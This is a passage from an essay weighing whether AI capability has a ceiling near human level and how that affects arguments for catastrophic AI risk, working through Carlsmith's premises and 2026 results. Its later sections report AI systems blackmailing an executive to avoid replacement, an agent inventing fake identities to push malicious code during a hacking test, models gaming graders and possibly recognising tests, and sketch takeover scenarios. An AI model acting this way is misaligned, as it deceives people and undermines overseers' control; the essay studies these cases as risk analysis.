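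Chollet also claimed that AI systems were extremely specialised, and he later designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The test can't show whether AI will exceed people, because people already solve all of it. But Astra's scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only do the narrow task it was built for.

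### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

Yudkowsky replies by asking why Chollet's arguments don't also apply to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket. Someone who judged the limits of intelligence by the best chimpanzees would have wrongly concluded that nobody could walk on the moon.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees refutes the general rule that the best members of a species show the limits of all minds, because under that rule humans couldn't exist. The comparison is much weaker evidence about how far AI can go beyond us. We would be far ahead of chimpanzees whether the limit on ability was just above our level or a million times higher, so the likelihood ratio favoring a high limit over a low one is close to 1. It is probably a little above 1, because if returns to brain size were about to run out, they would often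 have begun to shrink already, but the last tripling seems to have achieved a great deal.

It is hard to say how much larger brains contributed to human ability, because brain size isn't the only thing that changed. A chimpanzee's brain has roughly 28 billion neurons, about a third as many as a human's. Neuron counts alone clearly don't determine ability, however. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, though nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Humans have more neurons in the cortex, about 16 billion compared with under six billion in elephants. But Mortensen and colleagues counted about 37 billion in the equivalent part of a pilot whale's brain in 2014, and pilot whales don't appear to be cleverer than people.

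Differences among people are a poor guide too. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in a study of over 13,000 people in 2019. A brain one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10%, therefore goes with an IQ about three or four points higher:

0.19 to 0.24 × 15 IQ points = 2.9 to 3.6 points

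A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, a difference of between 11 and 12 successive increases of 10%. If each increase added three or four IQ points, the total would be between 30 and 45 points, but a chimpanzee is nothing like a person with an IQ of 60. Either the brain's organisation matters much more than its size, or the relationship between brain size and IQ among people doesn't extend to other species. In both cases, we can't use that relationship to predict what a brain ten times larger could do, let alone a computer.

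Yudkowsky has a better argument from the fossil record. Our ancestors' brains grew for several million years, although a larger brain needs more food. He thinks natural selection would have kept enlarging them only if each increase in size brought more benefit than the last, perhaps because the brain's organisation was improving at the same time. But if hunting and cooking gave our ancestors more energy, a larger brain could have become worth having even if it was no more useful than before. The fossil record therefore shows only that larger brains still brought some benefit, not that the benefit of each increase was growing.

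Culture makes comparing chimpanzees with humans even harder. People living 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but could not build rockets, so most of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut built up after the brain had stopped growing. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to over a hundred chimpanzees and about as many two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning from others.

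A small advantage in learning from others can have very large effects. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of the skills its parents had and invents one new skill. The number of skills settles where the losses equal the gains:

number of skills = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

With f at 0.5, the group has at most two skills. With f at 0.9 it has at most ten, and with f at 0.99 at most a hundred. A modest improvement in each learner, from 0.9 to 0.99, gives the group ten times as many skills. A fairly small difference between two species' brains could therefore lead to a huge difference in what they have achieved.

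This weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence that slightly better brains can do vastly more on their own. But it does little to support the view that AI has a low ceiling. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, so f for copying is 1 and the number of skills has no such limit. Separately, the copies may still be slow to discover anything new.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

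In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI will then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad discusses a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

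Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself until it far surpasses humans. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Resource shortages and the laws of physics eventually limit growth. And intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power that goes into it.

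His concern about the burden of proof is reasonable, because many things grow faster and faster for a while and then slow down. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about eight billion. A defender of the singularity could reply that the growth of world output has sped up over thousands of years, so further acceleration wouldn't be so extraordinary. But that pattern could also break, as the population trend did.

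The working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis until better evidence appeared. The published version recommends "low credence", so Thorstad seems to have become slightly less confident in rejecting it. In both versions, Thorstad remains open to persuasion.

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had supported his model by assuming that chips improved at a steady rate with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad rightly points out that the effort had grown enormously.

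But growth can accelerate even when each step is harder than the last, provided that the researchers improve quickly enough. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI. Each doubling of their ability takes d times as much research as the one before, and then lets them do twice as much research per month:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × d ÷ 2

If d is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. Any number of doublings would then fit into four years. If d is 3, the doublings take 12 months, 18 months, 27 months and so on, and progress slows down. So showing that d is greater than 1 isn't enough to show that progress slows down.

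Thorstad's 18-fold figure for chips is less damaging to the singularity hypothesis than it sounds, because it makes d surprisingly small. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. For the research per doubling to rise 18-fold, each doubling needed only about 14% more than the last, so d was about 1.14. If chips had designed their own successors, progress would have sped up as long as each doubling let them do over 14% more research. They may not have managed even that, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research, and the doublings couldn't have gone on forever anyway.

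Bottlenecks could stop AI systems from turning extra ability into extra research. Thorstad's example is a case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up nine-tenths of the work makes the whole process at most ten times faster. He is right that this would prevent an explosion. Yet a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so if a decade at the ordinary rate would take AI well past the human level, a year at the faster rate would too.

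Whether intelligence rises more slowly than computing power depends on how you measure it. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. Kelly had made a similar complaint, and Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of AI takes exponentially more computation. For chess and Go, the gains are in Elo ratings, where:

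odds of winning (ignoring draws) = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

Each extra 400 rating points makes a player's odds of winning ten times better. If a program's rating rises by 400 points every few years, its rating grows steadily while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) against people who predict an intelligence explosion, noting that exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

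Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, now fits that description, doubling every few months. One can object that task length doesn't measure intelligence, but it is closer to what people want to know than the number of transistors.

*rebooting the singularity* introduces a paper in which Tom Davidson and a co-author defend both a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. They present evidence that strong growth is plausible and a mathematical model of when to expect it. They also argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They seem to be right about the weak version, because Thorstad mostly objects to growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that research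 may still go a little beyond current knowledge even as ideas become harder to find. He argues that growth will slow down at some point, but AI could be far more capable than people by then.

### A proof that AI can't learn to be like us

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have an impossibility proof, which would be more decisive than any of these arguments. They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has flawless data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia must produce a program of limited length that behaves like a person. The standard is very low, because the program only has to be noticeably better than guessing at choosing a behaviour that a person might show.

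They prove that the task is intractable, which means that the computation it needs grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no computer could finish the larger cases. They do this by showing that a solution would also solve another problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone gives you a source of examples, each labelled yes or no. You know that either a short program can predict every label or no short program can do meaningfully better than tossing a coin, and you have to find out which.
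2. You give the examples to Dr Ingenia's method. If a perfect short program exists, the method should find one that beats guessing. If not, it can't.
3. You test the program it produces on new examples. If it beats guessing, there was a pattern.
4. You have now solved an intractable problem quickly, which is supposed to be impossible. So Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

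Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but here you use it on labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could be very good at learning what people do and useless on those labels. The proof does restrict the data to what a computer could generate quickly. Human behaviour fits that description if thinking is a kind of computation, but so does the output of a cryptographic function, which is designed to be as unpredictable as possible.

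The proof shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists already knew. Finding the shortest route round a list of cities is also intractable in general, but it is easy if the cities all lie along one road. To apply the proof to people, one would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy checks this by applying the proof to pictures instead of human behaviour. It would show that a computer can't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

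The proof also seems to conflict with the fact that children learn to behave like the people around them. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a baby has a learning method, and Dr Ingenia can use any method there is. The cases aren't identical, because children learn by interacting with people as well as by watching them. But babies succeed because they don't treat every possible pattern as equally likely, and a successful AI would presumably have helpful assumptions built in too.

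A result about an idealised machine shows that the real task is harder only if the idealisation makes the task easier in every respect. Giving Dr Ingenia perfect data makes the task easier, but requiring the method to work on any pattern makes it much harder, so the result doesn't show how hard the real task is.

Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would be difficult. It would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and an argument that no built-in assumptions could help. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and nobody else has proved that either.

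Even a repaired proof would have two gaps. First, it would describe how the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, but it wouldn't show that the problem becomes unmanageable at the level of complexity people deal with. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 possible tokens, and it predicted what people wrote next thousands of times more accurately than random guessing would have. Second, the proof would be about behaving like a person, and a machine can be better than us at something without resembling us. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go without seeing any human games.

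### Checking for a ceiling in 2026

If ability levelled off at or just below the human range, AI shouldn't have been able to solve problems that the best people had failed to solve for decades. It has now done this several times in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

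These results rule out a ceiling at the level of the best mathematicians, although with the Riemann hypothesis a person and an AI passed that level together. They don't show how much further AI can go. The record of what AI can't do in mathematics no longer supports the view that AI will level off soon, but someone could still hold that view and believe that human mathematicians would have found the same proofs in another fifty years.

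Cryptography provides a smaller example. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reports that in October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to work out where the unexplained "seed" numbers behind some widely used American encryption standards had come from. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. People had searched without success, but they were following a false lead, an official's recollection that the numbers came from a joke phrase. This case is therefore weaker evidence than the theorems are that AI is cleverer than the people who tried.

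Test results in cyber security show that AI ability has not fallen back or levelled off around the standard of a mediocre hacker. In April 2026 a model broke through the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that by December those two models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so the result doesn't show that they are better than the best human hackers.

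AI's clearest weakness is in an ordinary skill, visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

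This fits Kevin Kelly's view that minds have uneven abilities, and it is a good reason not to trust a model with a job that depends on seeing things correctly. People answer these questions easily, so we know that a physical system can, and the model's failure isn't a sign of a low limit on ability. It does show that an AI can be better than everyone at one thing without being even average at another. An AI that proves famous theorems may still be unable to do a job that requires reading a gauge correctly a thousand times in a row.

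### Tasks that limit any mind

For some tasks the ceiling really is close to us, or even below what we can already do. Two sensible people playing noughts and crosses always draw, and a superintelligence would only draw as well. MIRI has another example, in which a coin comes up heads 73% of the time. Someone who knows this can do no better than bet on heads every time and be right in 73% of cases. Someone who doesn't know it can use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous:

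probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 73 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 74/102, or about 72.5%, that the next flip is heads. A pocket calculator can do this calculation, and no predictor, however intelligent, can do better without measuring how the coin is thrown.

Weather can be forecast only so far ahead, and better measurements extend that limit slowly. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If they double every two days, measuring the weather 1,000 times more accurately adds only about ten doublings, or 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in the smallest movements of air grow faster. A better forecaster can make full use of the measurements but can't make up for missing ones.

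Kelly applies this to medicine. He thinks nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary experiments haven't been done, and he calls the opposite belief "thinkism". He is right that missing data can limit any mind, but the limit lasts only until someone collects the data. A more capable AI might choose better experiments or notice something overlooked in old ones. How much this would help would vary by disease.

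It can also be hard to tell whether information is missing or merely hidden. Guerzhoy mentions the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no intelligence can read it without the key. The seeds in the American standards also looked like unexplained random numbers, but they had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which left few enough possibilities for Claude to find the right one.

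## What weak support does to the case for catastrophic risk

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control often mention how much faster transistors switch than neurons, or how far humans have outdone chimpanzees. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence. How much that weakens the case for catastrophic risk depends on which steps of the case they support, so we need a version that lists its steps.

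### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated the brain's computing power, also makes a case like this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, and that make plans and understand how more power would help those plans succeed. Nearly any objective is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and a switched-off system can't pursue its objective. A capable planner with the wrong objective would therefore have a reason to seek power over people. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives.

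The table gives his probabilities for each premise by 2070. The short names are added here for convenience.

| Premise | Probability | Does it rest on brains or imagined computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Partly |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | No |
| Difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Slightly |
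| Damage: some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | No |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Partly |
| Catastrophe: that outcome destroys most of what the future could have been worth | 95% | No |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so you can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

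Carlsmith supports the feasibility claim with Cotra's brain-based forecast, a public forecasting site and a survey of AI experts, so the claim does not depend only on comparisons with brains.

In discussing disempowerment, Carlsmith lists limits of the brain that computers don't share, such as its size and how fast its neurons fire, though neuron speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. He is more careful about the argument that because we are cleverer than chimpanzees and control their fate, a cleverer AI would control ours. He calls it suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Most of his discussion is about practical matters, like whether an AI could hide what it was doing, steal money or take over automated factories.

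The difficulty premise uses an example from evolution. Carlsmith explains in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a 2022 talk, that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Selecting a system for its results doesn't guarantee that it will aim at those results. This analogy is better than most because it rests on a mechanism that training shares with evolution, and researchers can test AI systems for that mechanism directly.

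By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%. He said he had become more worried, especially about the premises from incentives to disempowerment. Those did not include feasibility, the premise that used Cotra's forecast.

### Changing one number, then two

Here is how the total changes when the two premises that depend most on brains take different values and the other four stay the same.

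| Feasibility | Disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 40% | 7.9% |
| 65% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 65% | 80% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 80% | 15.8% |

Revising the feasibility estimate can lower the total risk much more than it can raise it, because the estimate is already 65%. Carlsmith thought an estimate below 10% would be "weirdly confident," and even 10% leaves a total risk of nearly 1%.

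In late 2026 a low figure for feasibility is very hard to defend. AI has helped prove theorems that the best mathematicians had been unable to prove, and it has broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Carlsmith's definition requires nearly full automation of tasks like these. AI hasn't achieved that for research, but 2070 is more than 40 years away. With feasibility at 95%, the total is 7.5%.

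The last two rows of the table change both premises together, which is often right because one belief can support both. Suppose you give a 50% chance to the claim that more computation will keep making AI more capable until it far surpasses people. If the claim is true, you put feasibility at 80% and disempowerment at 50%. If it is false, you put them at 50% and 25%. Together, these give roughly Carlsmith's 65% and 40%.

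Suppose you now learn that the claim is false. Lowering only feasibility, to 50%, reduces the total to 4.0%. But the claim also partly supported your disempowerment figure, and lowering both reduces the total to 2.5%, about half of what it was. If you had learned that the claim was true, raising feasibility alone would have given 6.3%, and raising both would have given 7.9%. Changing one number at a time therefore understates how much a shared source of support matters, whether it turns out to be true or false.

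When Carlsmith put low and high values into all the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He warns that it is hard to imagine properly what you would believe if the earlier premises had come true. For example, if misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people's methods of controlling them would have failed badly, so you should be more pessimistic about the next step than you are today.

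### Does splitting the argument make the risk look smaller?

People are reluctant to give any controversial claim a probability of 99%. If you give each of six premises 90%, the product is 53%. If somebody splits the same argument into twelve premises and you still give each 90%, the product is 28%, although nothing about the world has changed.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that listing the steps towards catastrophe biases readers towards low estimates, and suggests asking instead how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose this requires someone to find a reliable way to make AI safe, every leading developer to use it, and the method to keep working as AI improves. If you give each of these 80%, the chance of success is 51%, so the risk appears to be 49%. Reluctance to give any step a probability near 100% makes the risk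 look smaller when the steps lead to catastrophe, but bigger when they lead to safety.

Carlsmith replied, in comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold. He also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. His total is a lower bound for this kind of risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

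### What is left when an argument fails

If you decide that comparisons with brains give no support to feasibility, it doesn't follow that feasibility is false. When you reject an argument, you stop multiplying your odds by its likelihood ratio and go back to the odds based on your starting probability and the rest of the evidence.

Say you started with even odds in 2021 and thought brain comparisons had a likelihood ratio of 2. Your odds would become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, close to Carlsmith's figure. If you then found the comparisons provided no evidence, you would return to 50%, and the total risk would fall from 5.3% to 4.0%.

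If what AI systems have done since then has a likelihood ratio of 20, your odds are 40 to 1 (98%) with the brain comparisons and 20 to 1 (95%) without them. The total risk is 7.7% with them and 7.5% without. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. A mistake about brains would hardly change the total risk now, though it would have changed it a bit in 2021.

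Your probability should fall below where it started only if you have evidence against the claim, such as a long slowdown in measured progress. A failed argument can be weak evidence of this kind. If able people have spent years looking for good reasons to believe something and the best they can offer is a bad one, perhaps there are no good ones. But this carries little weight once better evidence has turned up elsewhere.

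The rule applies to sceptics' arguments too. Stiefel and Coggan's calculation doesn't show that superintelligence is out of reach, but that doesn't mean anyone will build it.

### A case for doom that starts from the brain

Some cases for doom depend on brains much more openly than Carlsmith's. One from 2023 puts the chance of catastrophe above 90% unless governments take drastic and well-aimed action together. It goes roughly like this:

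1. Human-level thinking isn't very hard to create. Evolution, which has no foresight, managed it with a brain that runs on about ten watts.
2. Small changes to a mind can make it much more capable, since people differ a lot in ability although their brains are nearly the same.
3. Human-level thinking is extremely powerful. A hacker who thought ten times faster than the best people, did ten times as much at once and remembered most of the research on computer security could bring down most critical infrastructure.
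4. The goals of the first superhuman AIs need not have anything to do with what people value or asked for.

The first step is subject to the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe, and the second relies on differences between people, which are a poor guide to other kinds of mind. If you drop both steps and don't replace them, you have no reason to expect a superhuman AI soon.

Measurements can support the case for catastrophic risk better than these comparisons can. Trends in task length and algorithmic efficiency describe the machines people are worried about, and they give a rate of progress, which evolution doesn't. You can replace the imaginary hacker with the models that broke into the Security Institute's network. Nobody was defending that network, so the break-in is good evidence that AI can hack but weaker evidence that it could bring down a country's infrastructure.

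These replacements strengthen the first three steps but barely strengthen the case for the conclusion. The step about goals, that human values *need not* shape what an AI pursues, never depended on a comparison with brains. The author warns against assuming that language models think like people, since a model receives the word "bird" only as a number. To get above 90%, you would have to show that human values very probably won't shape an AI's goals, even though developers are trying hard to make sure they do, and that nobody will notice and fix the problem in time.

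The comparison with the brain matters more for the policies this case recommends. The case suggests that governments may have to restrict computing power to well below what it took to train GPT-4, or even GPT-3, because human brains are capable of dangerous thinking on 20 watts. But brains show only that such efficiency is possible, so justifying a limit that strict would require evidence that algorithms are improving quickly.

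### Hadshar's review

The evidence on what goals AI systems acquire therefore matters more to this case than anything about neurons. Hadshar (2023) reviewed that evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She read the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics.

She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers literally asked for rather than what they meant. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat race. Instead of finishing the race, the AI went round in a circle, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. She also found cases outside the laboratory. One system used in health care learned to predict what patients' treatment would cost. Because less money is spent on Black patients'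 care, it rated them as less ill than they were.

Hadshar found weaker evidence that AI systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but differ from them later. In one demonstration, researchers trained an AI on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. All the examples Hadshar found were demonstrations like this one, and none had caused real-world harm.

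The claim that AI systems will seek power had more support from theory than from observation. Mathematicians had proved that, in a standard model of decision-making, the best strategy for most objectives is to keep many options open, a simple form of power-seeking. But Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned. She called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive" and thought it hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

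Her review covers the middle of Carlsmith's argument. She did not examine in depth whether AI would become capable enough or whether it could win a struggle against people, so her verdict would be the same even if every comparison with brains turned out to be wrong.

### What has changed since 2023

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which language models handled email at an invented company. Models from several developers threatened to reveal an executive's affair after reading that the company planned to replace them. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the experiment shows what the models could do more than how often they would do it.

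In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found ten in which an AI agent had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

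In one run, Mythos 5 made up several identities to press a software maintainer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. It also wrote to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The code was never accepted, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute acknowledged that it had partly enabled what happened by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off some of the developers' safeguards.

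This case is far closer to the example that Hadshar couldn't find than anything in Hadshar's review. An AI that lies to get its code into other people's software is trying to gain a kind of power that its designers didn't intend. But this AI seems to have been trying to finish the challenge it had been given, and nothing suggests that it wanted to keep the power afterwards. I would call it specification gaming that involved seeking a small amount of power for a short time. It also fits what Carlsmith called "warning shots" in 2021, which included lying to people and getting unauthorised access to resources. He thought they should make us very worried.

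You might think that incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening by now if safe systems are much harder to build, and a 40% chance if they aren't. The second figure is still substantial because a hacking test with the safeguards off could cause them anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability of Carlsmith's difficulty premise from 40% to 57% and his total from 5.1% to 7.3%. Near-certainty about feasibility raises the total by about as much.

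There is evidence on the other side. Eight months before the GitHub incident, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he was still very worried about future ones. Newer models have also behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have been aware of being tested. Carlsmith expected this problem. A more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so a fall in incidents is hard to interpret unless you can tell whether the models recognise tests.

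### Christiano's warning

The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that you or Donald Trump would have as little chance of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

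Christiano's reason concerns how models are trained, not neurons. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains that training rewards a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as rewarding it for really helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was the run in which Mythos 5 invented its supporters on GitHub. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his mind about the timing because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had published its findings about Anthropic.

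Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, did compare AI with living things. He said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and that supervising a superintelligence would be like asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. Rejecting both comparisons would still leave Christiano's argument unanswered.

In an interview a week later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave separate figures for the next year: about a one in three chance of superintelligence if nobody slows down, and a takeover risk closer to 10% than to 1%. If a takeover this soon would require superintelligence, these imply:

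10% ÷ 33% = 30% chance of a takeover, given superintelligence

His actual estimate is probably higher, because he also said the risk is significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers imply a risk of 7.9% once dangerous systems are feasible. The two are estimating slightly different things, but most of the gap comes from different views about what happens after powerful AI exists, which no estimate of the brain's computing power can settle.

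Christiano's argument also has gaps. A model that games its grader behaves as if it wants a high score, which is far short of trying to take over the world. Gaining power would be one way to secure high scores, but so far the cheating has been fairly crude and people have caught a lot of it. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He doubts they will be enough for superintelligence, and thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of controlling it. This is an expert's judgement about systems nobody has built, so it deserves some weight, but less than a measurement would.

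### Would human-level AI be enough?

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to get far beyond people. It can hold even if Thorstad is right that AI's growth will slow, and even if AI never thinks thousands of times faster than we do. The systems Carlsmith describes need only beat the best people at some tasks that bring power. He doesn't assume that AI improves suddenly or that one system dominates all the others.

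Numbers could make up for a lack of brilliance. Take the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-6, which could do roughly 10^20 FLOP/s in training. Chips usually get much less out of their arithmetic when they write text, so assume a tenth of that speed. If the model needs 10^12 FLOP per token, like the largest models of 2024, the same chips could produce:

10^19 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token = 10^7 tokens per second

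At the ordinary speed of 54 tokens per second, that is enough for about 185,000 copies, each writing 20 times as fast as a good typist. The figure is rough, but only a very large error would make the number of copies small.

A company with 185,000 employees can survive a few dishonest ones, because most of the others would report them. But copies of a model all have the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to cheat will probably lead most of the others to cheat too, and the copies assigned to check the work may go along with it.

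People would still have large advantages. They own the data centres, can cut off the power, and would have other AI systems to help them. Carlsmith points out that a system which outperforms the best individuals may not outperform the best organisations with the best technology. So a low ceiling on ability is a good reason to lower the disempowerment figure. Lowering it from 40% to 15% and keeping his other numbers gives a total of 1.9%. Great headroom makes a catastrophe more likely, but the risk is worth taking seriously even without it.

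### Who has to prove what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities like these are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory of how they happen, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. Forecasters also can't build a track record on something that would happen at most once.

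Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and reviewers of his report gave figures from very low to 80%. One of the researchers Hadshar interviewed thought the best objection from "really smart people" was that the evidence is weaker than what we normally require for very expensive policies, and that anyone who accepted it would also have to believe many other people with strange-sounding predictions. The researcher agreed that this kind of evidence is weaker and easier to fake.

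The reply is that an unreliable estimate could be too low as easily as too high, and that doubt about a forecast of danger isn't evidence of safety. A government that does nothing until the estimates are more reliable is acting as if the risk were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for that number than for 5%. Precautions also take time. Christiano thinks AI companies would need at least several months, and possibly a year, to secure their research against theft. If he is right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, companies that wait for proof before starting may finish too late.

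Acting too early can also do harm. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that this plausibly did more harm than good.

I think both sides are partly right, because how good an estimate has to be depends on what you want to use it for. A policy is worth its cost if:

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the policy removes × harm of a catastrophe > cost of the policy

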